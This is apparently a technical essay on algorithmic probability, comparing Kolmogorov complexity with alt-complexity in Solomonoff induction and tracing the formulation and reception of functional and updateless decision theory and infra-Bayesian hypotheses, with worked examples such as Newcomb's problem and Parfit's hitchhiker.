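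Lang's procedure doesn't carry over to beginnings of sequences. The weights of separate finite strings add up to at most 1, but 0, 01 and 011 are all beginnings of the same sequence, so their probabilities overlap, and the sum over all beginnings has no limit. The codewords would have to overlap too, and the procedure would have to assign them before it was clear which sequences would gain weight.

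According to Day (2009), in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*, Gács proved that for infinitely many strings the gap exceeds a version of the inverse Ackermann function of their length, which grows extremely slowly. Day's paper raises that lower bound. For an upper bound, interstice noted that the gap is at most about the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence's length, which grows no faster than roughly the logarithm of the length. A reader suggested adding the correction to Soares's post, whose notes mention only the constant.

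Soares had defined both measures for functions, and Lang later argued that the coding theorem probably fails for functions as well. Step 2 of the procedure works because one can see that a program has halted with output x. But no finite test can show that a program computes a given function on all of its infinitely many inputs, so nobody can keep the running totals. For example, a program might sort every list anyone has tried and fail on the next. Lang concluded that many of the commenters on Soares's post had probably been wrong, unless someone finds an entirely different proof.

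Vanessa Kosoy had run into the same doubt in her own work. Her original definition of an agent's intelligence used Kolmogorov complexity, because she had assumed that it matched the log-probability up to a constant. A colleague questioned this, and she switched. In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the intelligence of an agent is

−log (the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the agent),

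where one draws the policy from a fixed distribution, such as a simplicity prior. If the logarithm is to base 2 and one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the agent scores 10. The definition selects programs by the expected quality of what they do, which is harder to compute than their output, so the coding theorem doesn't obviously apply. Kosoy didn't know whether the two versions really differ, but was "pretty sure" that the log-probability was right if they did. Her choice is safe either way, because it doesn't depend on the equivalence.

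While people believed that the two measures differed only by a constant, they could prefer alt-complexity for its elegance without giving anything up. One commenter called it more natural from many perspectives and added that the choice made little technical difference. Without the constant, anyone who chooses alt-complexity has to check which theorems about the other measure still hold.

### Solomonoff induction without the shortest program

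Lang did much of this work in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, published on 26 November 2025. He assumes that the world's history is the output of a universal monotone machine running on random code, so M(x) is the probability that history begins with x. A hypothesis is any semimeasure that some monotone machine produces from coin tosses. For example, "every bit is 1" and "each bit is 1 with probability 0.7" are both hypotheses.

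Every input that makes the universal machine write anything begins with a code for some monotone machine. Lang gives a hypothesis ν the weight

P(ν) = Σ 2^(−length of code), over all codes that produce ν,

which is Soares's sum applied to hypotheses. His mixture theorem then states that, for every x,

M(x) = Σ P(ν) × ν(x), over all hypotheses ν.

The short proof groups all inputs by the hypothesis their code produces. The part of each input after the code is random noise fed to the machine that the code describes, so the definition of M becomes the sum on the right.

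The standard version uses the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that outputs ν's number in a computable list of hypotheses. The resulting sum matches M only up to a constant factor, as Troiani and Murfet (2026) also note in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. Lang objects that the standard theorem has little to do with Kolmogorov complexity, since it would hold for almost any weights one can approximate from below. His own weights follow from the definition of M, and he doesn't need a second universal machine to define K. He finds his weights easier to justify and the proofs more elegant.

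He also concedes three drawbacks. The standard weights are computable from below, meaning a program can produce estimates that only rise and approach the true value. His weights probably aren't computable in this way, because no known method can tell whether two codes produce the same hypothesis.

His weights also depend much more heavily on the choice of machine. Changing the machine that defines K changes the standard weights by at most a constant factor. Lang credits Cole Wyeth, who commented on a draft, with an argument that no such constant exists for P. The argument uses a second universal machine that needs longer codes, such as one that needs every code written twice. A hypothesis with a single 10-bit code on the first machine then has a single 20-bit code on the second. A hypothesis with 64 codes of 15 bits has 64 codes of 30 bits, so its total weight falls from 2⁻⁹ to 2⁻²⁴. This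 second hypothesis was simpler than the first on the old machine, by 9 bits to 10, but is more complex on the new one, by 24 bits to 20. The ratio between old and new weights grows without limit as hypotheses need longer codes.

The last drawback is that Lang knows of no optimality result for his weights like the one for the standard weights. In Solomonoff induction, if the true hypothesis has weight w, the predictor's total expected future error is at most −log w. Among all weights that are computable from below, the standard ones give the best such bound for every hypothesis, up to a constant. Lang points out that the standard weights don't necessarily beat his, though, since his probably aren't computable from below.

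Lang concludes that the standard prior is probably the better basis for further theory, while his own is more natural. He found one theorem that becomes much cleaner, but several useful properties disappear. Soares made a stronger claim for elegance: he recommended abandoning Kolmogorov complexity and conjectured that many theorems would become cleaner.

Wyeth suggested a way to get both. If the hypotheses could be listed so that each appears exactly once, a universal machine built on that list would give each hypothesis a single code, and the sum would have only one term. With another adjustment to the machine, the weights would match the standard ones up to a constant. Such lists exist for computable functions, but it is an unverified guess that one exists for these semimeasures.

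### Does the prior matter if M stays the same?

A commenter asked Lang why anyone should care about the weights on hypotheses when both versions lead to essentially the same M. Lang answered with an example in which the only hypotheses are A, B, and "toss a coin, then follow A on heads and B on tails". A prior that gives each a third makes exactly the same predictions as one that gives A and B a half each. He first suggested that such differences could matter in practice, because a prior that puts all its weight on the coin-toss hypothesis can never update. The commenter pointed out that the updating then happens inside that hypothesis. Lang agreed and withdrew the claim that the differences were practical.

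The two priors still differ in the error bound they provably guarantee. If a hypothesis has exactly 64 codes, each 15 bits long, Lang's weights bound the total error by 9 bits, while counting only the shortest code gives a bound of 15 bits. The actual error is the same in both cases. Another participant added that some designs for idealised agents use the weights directly, so the form of the prior affects what the agent does, though this is arguably a flaw in those designs. The two priors are therefore equivalent, up to a constant factor, for questions about the probability of a sequence, but they differ on how probable or simple a single hypothesis is. Elegance is a reasonable way to choose between them for the first kind of question, but it isn't enough for the second, because the answers differ.

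Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that even two versions of M that stay within a constant factor of each other can make different predictions. For example, one could give the next bit an 80 per cent chance of being 1 and the other 40 per cent, while the probabilities they assign to each longer sequence differ by no more than a factor of 3.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the method works. Building on earlier work, he proves that the same class of predictors has many equivalent definitions. For example, one can replace the fair coin tosses fed to the universal machine with tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. A program's probability then depends on its mixture of heads and tails as well as its length, so shorter programs are no longer always more probable, yet the class of predictors is unchanged. These predictors are provably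 reliable because of dominance, which means they give every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any rival hypothesis gives it. Sterkenburg sees no clear role for Occam's razor beyond that. His objection applies equally to Lang's prior and the standard one. Lang calls his weights natural because they follow from feeding the machine fair coin tosses, but one could choose many other kinds of input.

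Troiani and Murfet give a different kind of reason to take the sum over programs seriously, by linking Solomonoff induction to the statistics of models with adjustable parameters. A Bayesian using such a model averages its predictions over all parameter settings. Troiani and Murfet construct a program that uses random bits to pick a region of the parameter space, narrows it down as it goes, and generates data accordingly. The probability that it produces any given data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian average. Since M includes this program, M's code length for n data points is at most that of the best parameter setting plus about λ log n, where λ is roughly an effective number of parameters. λ is half the number of parameters if none are redundant, and smaller if many settings give the same predictions.

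This is close to Soares's idea that redundant descriptions make a model simpler. But Troiani and Murfet took their main inspiration from an earlier result about two-part codes, which describe one member of the model class and then use it to describe the data. When the true distribution belongs to the class, the extra length of such a code also grows as λ log n. So a single well-chosen description gains as much from the redundancy as their bound on the sum over all programs does, to within a bounded amount.

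## Functional decision theory: a formulation chosen for its audience

In 2017, five years before Soares recommended alt-complexity for its elegance, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published functional decision theory. They described agents that choose one action at a time because that was easier to explain, although they preferred a version in which agents choose a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. They also gave a new name to ideas that LessWrong readers already knew under an older one. Philosophers have since responded, and their responses give some evidence of whether these concessions to the audience worked.

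### Newcomb's problem

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the theory with its rivals on a problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and left B empty otherwise.

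| Agent takes | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent that has observed x chooses the act a with the highest value of

E(V | act = a, observation = x),

where V is the utility of the outcome and the bar means "given". Taking only B is strong evidence that B is full, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent takes only B.

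Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent maximises

E(V | do(act = a), observation = x).

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the act to a, recalculates whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged, including the contents of B. If the agent thinks B is full with probability p, taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. The predictor expects this, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

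EDT has trouble with a different problem. Suppose a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter only in two cases: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 when she reads it, or there are termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying is perfect evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites, so a CDT agent refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and refuses to pay in this one.

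### From acts to outputs to policies

Yudkowsky's earlier answer, timeless decision theory (TDT), treats a decision as the output of a computation that may run in several places. An accurate predictor has to work out what the agent's computation will return, so when the agent imagines a different output, it should also imagine a different prediction. In Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent compares a world where it takes only box B and B is probably full with a world where it takes both boxes and B is probably empty. The agent still updates on what it sees before it chooses.

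In 2009 Yudkowsky had not yet published TDT, and the computer engineer Wei Dai had little hope that he soon would. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) drew on forum discussions and his own ideas to put together an alternative, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent is an algorithm that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The world is a program that calls this algorithm, perhaps more than once, and the agent evaluates how the program would run for each possible output.

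Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $10,000 only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it has nothing to gain by paying. A UDT agent still considers both outcomes of the toss. With a perfect predictor, paying leaves it with an average of ($0 + $10,100)/2 = $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100, so it pays. With an imperfect predictor, paying is still better as long as it raises the chance that he predicts payment by more than 1 percentage point.

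McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out Dai's original version and his later improvement as formulas. In UDT 1.0, an agent with input x chooses the output y that maximises

Σ M(x, y, E) × U(E), over all possible histories E,

where U(E) is the utility of a history and M(x, y, E) is the probability that E happens if the algorithm returns y on input x. Dai left M to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a policy f before it looks at its input, by maximising

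Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

and then does whatever f assigns to the input it receives.

Functional decision theory (FDT) goes back to Pearl's operator. Write F(x) for the output of the agent's decision function on observation x. In the published version, the agent chooses the act a that maximises

E(V | do(F(x) = a)).

The operator now changes everything that depends on the function's output, including things the agent's body doesn't cause. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of dependence subjunctive dependence. If two calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6,288 and 1,048, both outputs depend on the same sum, but if both calculators happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. In Newcomb's problem the prediction depends on F, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as under EDT. The termites don't depend on F, so an FDT agent ignores the letter's demand.

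The observation x appears in the formula only to select which output the agent is choosing. Suppose box B is also transparent, and the predictor fills it if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An FDT agent who sees the million still leaves the $1,000. It counts the possibility that B was empty, so it values leaving the $1,000 at about $990,000 and taking it at about $11,000. EDT and CDT agents treat the full box as given and compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues only people she expects to pay her afterwards, has the same structure.

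| Theory | The agent varies | It holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | its act | its observation, while all other beliefs shift with the evidence |
| CDT | its act | its observation and everything the act doesn't cause |
| TDT | the output of its computation | its observation and everything that doesn't depend on the output |
| UDT 1.0 | its output for the input it received | its original beliefs about which programs make up the world |
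| UDT 1.1 | its whole policy | its original beliefs about which programs make up the world |
| FDT, as published | the output of its decision function for its observation | everything that doesn't depend on that output |
| FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer it | the policy its decision function returns | everything that doesn't depend on that policy |

### Why they changed the name and the style

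*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) gave a second account of FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*. A draft of the paper describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. That description doesn't explain why FDT needed a new name. The explanations come from comments on LessWrong, including some by Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger and some that relay Soares's own words.

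One reason for the new name was that "UDT" had become ambiguous, since people used it, often with a modifier, for a range of theories. "UDT 1.1" was more exact but awkward to say, and Bensinger thought "UDT" was less likely to catch on. The new name referred to the whole family of theories in which an agent chooses by imagining different outputs of a fixed decision function.

Another reason for the causal formulation was that it would be easier to explain to working decision theorists. Dai's formulation was closer to EDT. A reader who knows Pearl's version of CDT has only two changes to learn in the FDT paper. The agent intervenes on its decision function instead of its act, and an observation changes where it intervenes instead of what it believes. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, called the article "introductory".

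FDT also commits its supporters to less than UDT does. Some supporters of UDT take it to include a view about how to reason about one's own place among many possible observers. On that view, only decisions matter, and expectations about what one will experience make no sense. A reader can accept FDT without accepting this. Yudkowsky and Soares also avoid taking a position on free will or the metaphysics of possible worlds. A theory that claims less is easier to defend as well as to explain, so this reason for preferring FDT isn't only about presentation.

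The new name soon became ambiguous too. Because the paper's formulas look causal, some people began to use "FDT" only for the more causal variants of UDT, although Bensinger said the name originally referred to the whole family. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, defines UDT as picking the best policy according to the agent's prior beliefs, which corresponds to version 1.1.

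The published FDT resembles version 1.0 in this respect. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer to intervene on the whole function and choose a policy. They add that the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents, "so far as we can tell", and that they set it aside "for ease of exposition". The policy version is shorter in McAllister's notation, because x drops out of the formula. The published version's advantage is its closer resemblance to CDT, which helps only readers who already know CDT.

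### Two rooms and two buttons

Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best policy. In February 2010 he described an apparent counterexample and proposed UDT 1.1 to deal with it. In a simple problem of the same kind, two people wake up in separate rooms, one red and one blue. Each presses button A or button B, and if they press different buttons, each gets $100. They can't communicate, but they use the same decision procedure and know it.

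| Policy | In the red room | In the blue room | Each person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | A | B | $100 |
| 3 | B | A | $100 |
| 4 | B | B | $0 |

If the procedure chooses a policy, it only has to break the tie between policies 2 and 3, for example by taking the one listed first. Both people then choose policy 2. The one in the red room presses A, the one in the blue room presses B, and each gets $100.

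Suppose instead that the procedure chooses an action only for the room it is in. The person in the red room then has to estimate what it returns in the blue room. If she thinks it returns A there with probability q, pressing A is worth $100 × (1 − q) to her and pressing B is worth $100 × q. With no information, she sets q at 1/2, finds a tie and presses the first button, A. The person in the blue room reasons the same way and also presses A, so neither gets anything. If each thought the other was more likely to press A, both would press B. If each assumed the other would match whatever she did, she would expect to get nothing from either button.

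Choosing an action can still succeed if the estimates happen to be right. If the person in the red room is sure that the procedure returns B in the blue room, and the person in the blue room is sure that it returns A in the red room, they will press different buttons. In a debate about Dai's similar scenario, one participant argued from this that UDT 1.0 could already handle it, given a suitable mathematical intuition. Another called this cheating, because whoever supplies the intuition has already chosen the policy. That objection seems right, since the formula is supposed to find the solution.

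One LessWrong writer, whose own posts on UDT had always assumed version 1.1, called the published FDT a downgrade and said the footnote was wrong. Soares first replied that he knew of no case that needed policy choice without also involving coordination among several agents. He added that much of what he used to attribute to policy choice comes from not updating on observations. The blackmail cases support him. An FDT agent refuses to pay because refusing makes blackmail less likely, and it can reason this way while choosing a single action.

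But the button problem also works with one person. She wakes up in a red or a blue room and presses a button, while a predictor works out which button she would have pressed in the other room. She gets $100 if the two buttons differ. After thinking about such problems in terms of a predictor, Soares agreed that it was incorrect to say policy choice "only matters in multi-agent dilemmas". He kept a weaker claim, that policy choice matters only in problems one can transform into multi-agent problems where the winning strategy requires agents to coordinate before they observe anything. This is close to true by definition, since agents who coordinate in advance on what to do after each observation are in effect choosing a policy.

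Despite the objection, the two versions are equivalent for the class of dilemmas in the paper, and the published one is a reasonable simplification for them. The footnote extended the equivalence too far beyond that class.

### Dai's disagreement about counterfactuals

Dai's position suggests that FDT differs from UDT in more than branding, though one LessWrong participant called it "just a branding change". Soares recalled that Dai didn't endorse the paper's use of graphs to reason about what would happen if the agent's function had a different output, and that this was one reason Dai declined to be a co-author.

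The difficulty is that a function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If F(x) is "take only B", then asking what would happen if it were "take both" is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Philosophers call such a question counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it with a graph that shows what depends on what, and assume the agent already has the right graph. They say that working out how to derive such graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

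According to Soares, Dai hoped for a method based on conditional probabilities over logical facts. A footnote in the paper gives a formula of this kind,

E(V | F(x) = a),

which has no "do" and needs no graph. Yudkowsky and Soares set it aside because nobody had defined probabilities conditional on a false logical sentence. Soares said that he had tried to keep the paper's formalism general enough to allow Dai's approach, though its emphasis was elsewhere.

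The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose a predictor ignores how people reason and fills B if they have a certain gene. Of those who take only B, 90 per cent have the gene, compared with 10 per cent of those who take both. If the agent conditions on its function's output, B is full with probability 0.9 given "only B" and 0.1 given "both", so the outputs are worth $900,000 and $101,000. In the graph, however, the gene doesn't depend on the function, so the probability that B is full is the same for either output, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares discuss a similar predictor who looks only at eye colour, and their agent takes both boxes.

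A defender of conditioning could answer that an agent who knows its own reasoning learns nothing further about its genes from the result, in which case the two approaches agree again. Whether this answer works depends on what the agent knows about itself and on how the missing probabilities are defined. Until someone defines them, we can't prove the approaches equivalent or say exactly where they differ. The approaches agree on Newcomb's problem, but the choice between them is more than a matter of presentation.

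### How decision theorists received it

Philosophers are divided about Newcomb's problem, so Levinstein and Soares, writing with sceptical readers in mind, relied on cases where they expected wide agreement. In one, Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. You value your life at $1,000, and for $1 you can buy a truly random coin, which Death can't predict, to decide where you go. The coin raises your chance of survival from zero to one half. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed. If it thinks he is in Damascus with probability p, Aleppo seems worth $1,000 × p and Damascus seems worth $1,000 × (1 − p), so one of the two always seems worth at least $500. Using the coin is worth only $499 after its price, so the agent doesn't buy it. An FDT agent sees that both cities are worth nothing without the coin, and buys it.

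They also present FDT as structurally very similar to CDT, summarising the difference as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." As in the 2017 paper, a note mentions that the version they favour differs further from CDT. They admit that FDT remains underspecified without a theory of counterpossible reasoning, but a leading philosophy journal still published the paper.

The 2017 paper had less success. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz published parts of the referee report he had written on it for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round and the editors rejected it. Schwarz thought that it made a significant point but fell short on clarity, coherent argument and its treatment of earlier work. He also disagreed with the theory, but said that this was not a reason to reject the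 paper.

Schwarz's first complaint concerned the causal style. Suppose both boxes are transparent and B is empty. If you ask what would happen if the agent took only B, the natural answer is that it would get nothing. FDT instead requires asking what would happen if FDT recommended taking only B, in which case B would probably be full. Schwarz found that Yudkowsky and Soares moved between the two questions. If they meant the first, FDT would be a special case of CDT as several of CDT's main proponents define it. But they can't always mean the first, because refusing to pay blackmail is valuable mainly in situations where no blackmail arrives, so the agent has nothing to refuse. He suggested dropping all claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently. The resemblance to CDT was meant to help decision theorists, but it obscured the theory for at least one of them.

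Schwarz also objected to supposing something impossible. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes would imply both that box B is empty and that it holds a million dollars. He asked why the agent couldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes", which is possible even if it is false. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected-utility reasoning from simpler constraints on preferences, extends to FDT. Schwarz doubted this because supposing an impossibility may leave an agent with incoherent probabilities.

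The rest of Schwarz's disagreement concerns fit. In one of the paper's examples, a blackmailer threatens to do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000, and she makes the threat only if she expects payment. If she wrongly expects it 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs an agent $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying $1 once, and calls refusing "insane". He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that FDT agents end up richer overall, while Schwarz replies that anyone who actually faces the threat does better by paying. Which agents do better depends on whether one compares them before or after they learn their situation.

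In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill observes that many rationalists take FDT very seriously but academic decision theorists don't. In his best-known counterexample, an agent must take one of two boxes and can see a bomb in the left one. Taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death, since an agent with a policy of taking the left box almost always saves $100 and almost never finds a bomb there.

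A critic argued on LessWrong in 2026 that FDT is too incomplete to recommend anything, because a predictor's model is rarely an exact copy of the agent and nobody has explained how a similar but different algorithm would behave if the agent's algorithm had a different output. The critic also counted no academic decision theorists who accept FDT, having removed Levinstein after learning that he doesn't. One reply was that causal theories rest on an idea of intervention that is just as hard to explain. Another reply disputed the count because many accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies and research organisations and a good share of them accept some form of FDT, though it gave no figures.

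A more technical reply was an attempt to derive dependence by proof instead of from statistics. One twin is in a red room and the other is in a blue room, and each must cooperate or defect. Suppose their decision procedure cooperates in the red room. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout its reasoning gives equally valid reasoning for the blue room, so the other twin cooperates too. This argument works for exact symmetry but doesn't cover the critic's main case, an approximate predictor. In the two-button problem, the same symmetry would lead both people to press the same button and get nothing, which also shows why they need to choose a policy.

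These reactions are better evidence about whether philosophers accept FDT than about whether its presentation was clear. Schwarz stated the main idea accurately and still rejected it. On LessWrong, one reader found FDT much clearer than UDT, so the new formulation may have helped people who already liked the ideas. The causal style made the theory look familiar to academic readers, but it also encouraged them to judge it as a rival answer to the question CDT addresses.

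### FDT as a theory of commitment

One writer on the EA Forum has proposed dropping that comparison. Most people on both sides agree that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail, if one could. So the writer suggests making a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, and calls the study of what this covers "commitment theory". An agent that has made the commitment refuses blackmail and takes the left box in MacAskill's example. It doesn't need to believe that it changes the past, and it can even agree with Schwarz that the act is irrational at the time.

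The proposal turns a consequence into a definition, much as some algebra textbooks define primes by a property that others prove. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that FDT agents act as they would ideally have committed to act, but they presented this as an advantage of the theory. The new version is explicitly meant to be more presentable. Its author says they prefer a different framing, but thinks this one will seem more reasonable to people who find FDT absurd.

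The author also claims that commitment theory gives the same recommendations as FDT, which is true only if we exclude predictions made before the agent commits. Suppose a predictor studied an agent and filled the boxes last year, and the agent first considers the commitment today. An FDT agent takes only box B. An agent who reasons causally has no reason to include this case in its commitment, because committing now can't affect the boxes. The author replies that such cases don't matter because hardly anyone has predicted people in enough detail before they made the commitment. Commitment theory also needs an account of counterfactuals, as its author acknowledges. An agent that faces someone similar but not identical to itself still has to work out how far the other's choice depends on its own, and Dai and Soares disagreed about how to do that.

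## Causal and acausal forms of one decision problem

Yudkowsky and Soares left open how an agent should work out what depends on its decision. In infra-Bayesianism, part of the answer is what a hypothesis takes as input, which can be the agent's whole policy, its individual actions or neither. Kosoy and Appel defined all three kinds of hypothesis and studied when one can replace another. Hypotheses that take whole policies can express almost any problem in which someone predicts the agent, while those that take actions are closer to what a learning algorithm could use.

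### What a hypothesis is about

A history is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. The three forms below omit the b terms of a general infradistribution.

| Form | What a hypothesis consists of | How the agent's choices can matter |
|---|---|---|
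| Acausal | a set of distributions over histories for each policy | in any way, including through predictions about situations that never arise |
| Pseudocausal | a single set of distributions over histories | by contradicting some of the histories |
| Causal | a set of environments | only through the actions it takes |

The original definitions were unwieldy. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, an early post on the theory, imposes nine conditions on every hypothesis, plus one more on causal hypotheses and one more on pseudocausal hypotheses. Appel later called the post "somewhat embarrassing" and reduced the nine conditions to five.

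Appel also found a tidier way to tell the three forms apart. One can write a hypothesis from the agent's point of view, with its choices as inputs, or from outside, with the agent as one part of the world. Either version can describe whole histories at once or proceed step by step. Appel asked what a state of the world must record for translations between these four versions to give the same result by every route. Recording the policy and the history gives the acausal form, recording only the history gives the pseudocausal form, and recording an environment gives the causal form. He thought it more fruitful to study such translations than to settle on the "right" kind of hypothesis.

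### Histories and environments

A single distribution over histories contains almost all the information in an environment. Given any history and any action with a positive probability, the agent can calculate the probability of each next observation, and those probabilities make up an environment. Conversely, an environment and a probability for each action determine a distribution over histories. Shah at first called the two equivalent for ordinary Bayesian beliefs. Appel replied that a distribution over histories, unlike an environment, has no place to insert a policy, and Shah agreed. The two are interchangeable only for predicting what each action leads to next, and only if the agent gives every action a positive probability.

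This conversion can lose information contained in a set of distributions. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and rewards the agent on tails only if the agent would have paid on heads. This problem has four histories.

| Prediction | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| the agent pays | it pays $100 | it gets $10,000 |
| the agent refuses | it refuses and loses nothing | it gets nothing |

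Suppose the agent averages the two rows into one distribution, so that each history has a probability of 1/4. If it treats this distribution as an environment, it has an even chance of receiving $10,000 after tails, whether or not it would pay after heads. Paying after heads only costs it $100, so it refuses.

If the agent keeps the rows as two separate distributions, it can compare each with its own policy. An agent that refuses contradicts the history in which it pays. Kosoy and Appel count a contradiction as the best possible outcome, so Murphy, who picks the worst distribution for the agent, tends to avoid distributions that the agent's policy contradicts. On a utility scale where losing $100 is worth 0 and both $10,000 and a contradiction are worth 1, breaking even is worth about 0.01.

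| Agent's policy | Value if Murphy picks the payer's row | Value if Murphy picks the refuser's row | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 | 0.5 |
| refuse | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

The agent therefore pays. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* reaches the same result using losses instead of utilities. In any ordinary environment with these payoffs, refusing would be better, because when the agent sees tails, it has not yet taken any action that the reward could depend on.

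### Fixing every policy in advance

The agent can still use environments if a contradiction becomes an outcome inside them. The translation into causal form has three steps.

1. For each policy the agent might follow, build an environment in which the predictor has already predicted that policy.
2. If the agent ever departs from the policy fixed in its environment, send it to an imaginary state called Nirvana, which is at least as good as any real outcome.
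3. Judge each policy by its worst case across all these environments.

Murphy chooses the environment, and if a wrong prediction would give the agent a good enough chance of Nirvana, he chooses the one whose fixed policy matches the agent's own. The agent can then plan as if the predictor were always right. A comment on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* describes this as reasoning only about the diagonal of a matrix that pairs each of the agent's policies with each fixed policy. The construction relies on the agent judging by the worst case, and Appel noted that an agent that judged by the best case would need a hell in place of Nirvana.

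Translating a hypothesis from acausal to pseudocausal form can change the decision problem, because it lets Murphy choose a wrong prediction. The next step, from pseudocausal to causal form, replaces a contradiction with Nirvana and does not change the value of any policy.

The translation yields a more restrictive kind of model, in which a hidden state changes in response to the agent's actions and the agent sees only part of it. Machine learning researchers call the ordinary version a partially observable Markov decision process. Appel thinks a practical algorithm is much more likely for problems in this form. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* goes further, presenting the theory as an approximation to functional decision theory that can run as code in a learning agent. It supports this with hand-worked examples and a theorem about optimal policies, but includes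 no program.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

When a reader couldn't see how Parfit's hitchhiker fit into the theory, Appel worked the problem out in both forms. The driver rescues the hitchhiker if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach the city, and her predictions are 99 per cent accurate. Dying in the desert is worth 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5.

In the acausal form, each policy has its own distribution. The driver rescues a payer with probability 0.99, so paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396. She rescues a refuser with probability 0.01, so refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. These figures stay the same once the hitchhiker is in the city, because the update adds the value of the branch in which he died, and that value is 0.

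The causal form has two environments, one for each prediction the driver could have made. If she predicted that the hitchhiker would pay, she rescues him with probability 0.99, and he reaches Nirvana if he then refuses. If she predicted that he would refuse, she rescues him with probability 0.01, and he reaches Nirvana if he then pays.

| Hitchhiker's policy | Driver predicted payment | Driver predicted refusal | Worst case, N = 100 | Worst case, N = 1 |
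|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × N | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| refuse | 0.99 × N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With N = 100, a payer whom the driver mispredicts has an expected utility of 1, so Murphy prefers the correct prediction and the causal form gives the same values as the acausal one. With N = 1, a mispredicted payer's expected utility is only 0.01, so Murphy chooses misprediction. The hitchhiker still pays, but only because of a 1 per cent chance of Nirvana, and the rescue that paying normally secures no longer affects the decision.

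Appel called the two figures suspiciously close and said that small changes to the problem would produce wrong decisions. For example, suppose the hitchhiker could instead walk out of the desert but would damage his health, making that outcome worth 0.1. In the acausal form he should wait for the driver and pay, since 0.396 is more than 0.1. In the causal form with N = 1, waiting and paying is worth 0.01, so he walks. For paying to have the right value, 0.01 × N must be at least 0.396, so N must be at least 39.6.

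### When the translation is fair

The problem for the hitchhiker is that he usually dies before he can disprove a wrong prediction. The translation works if an agent whose behavior was predicted wrongly has a real chance of reaching a situation where it can act against the prediction. Appel calls this a fairness condition, and pseudocausality is its formal version.

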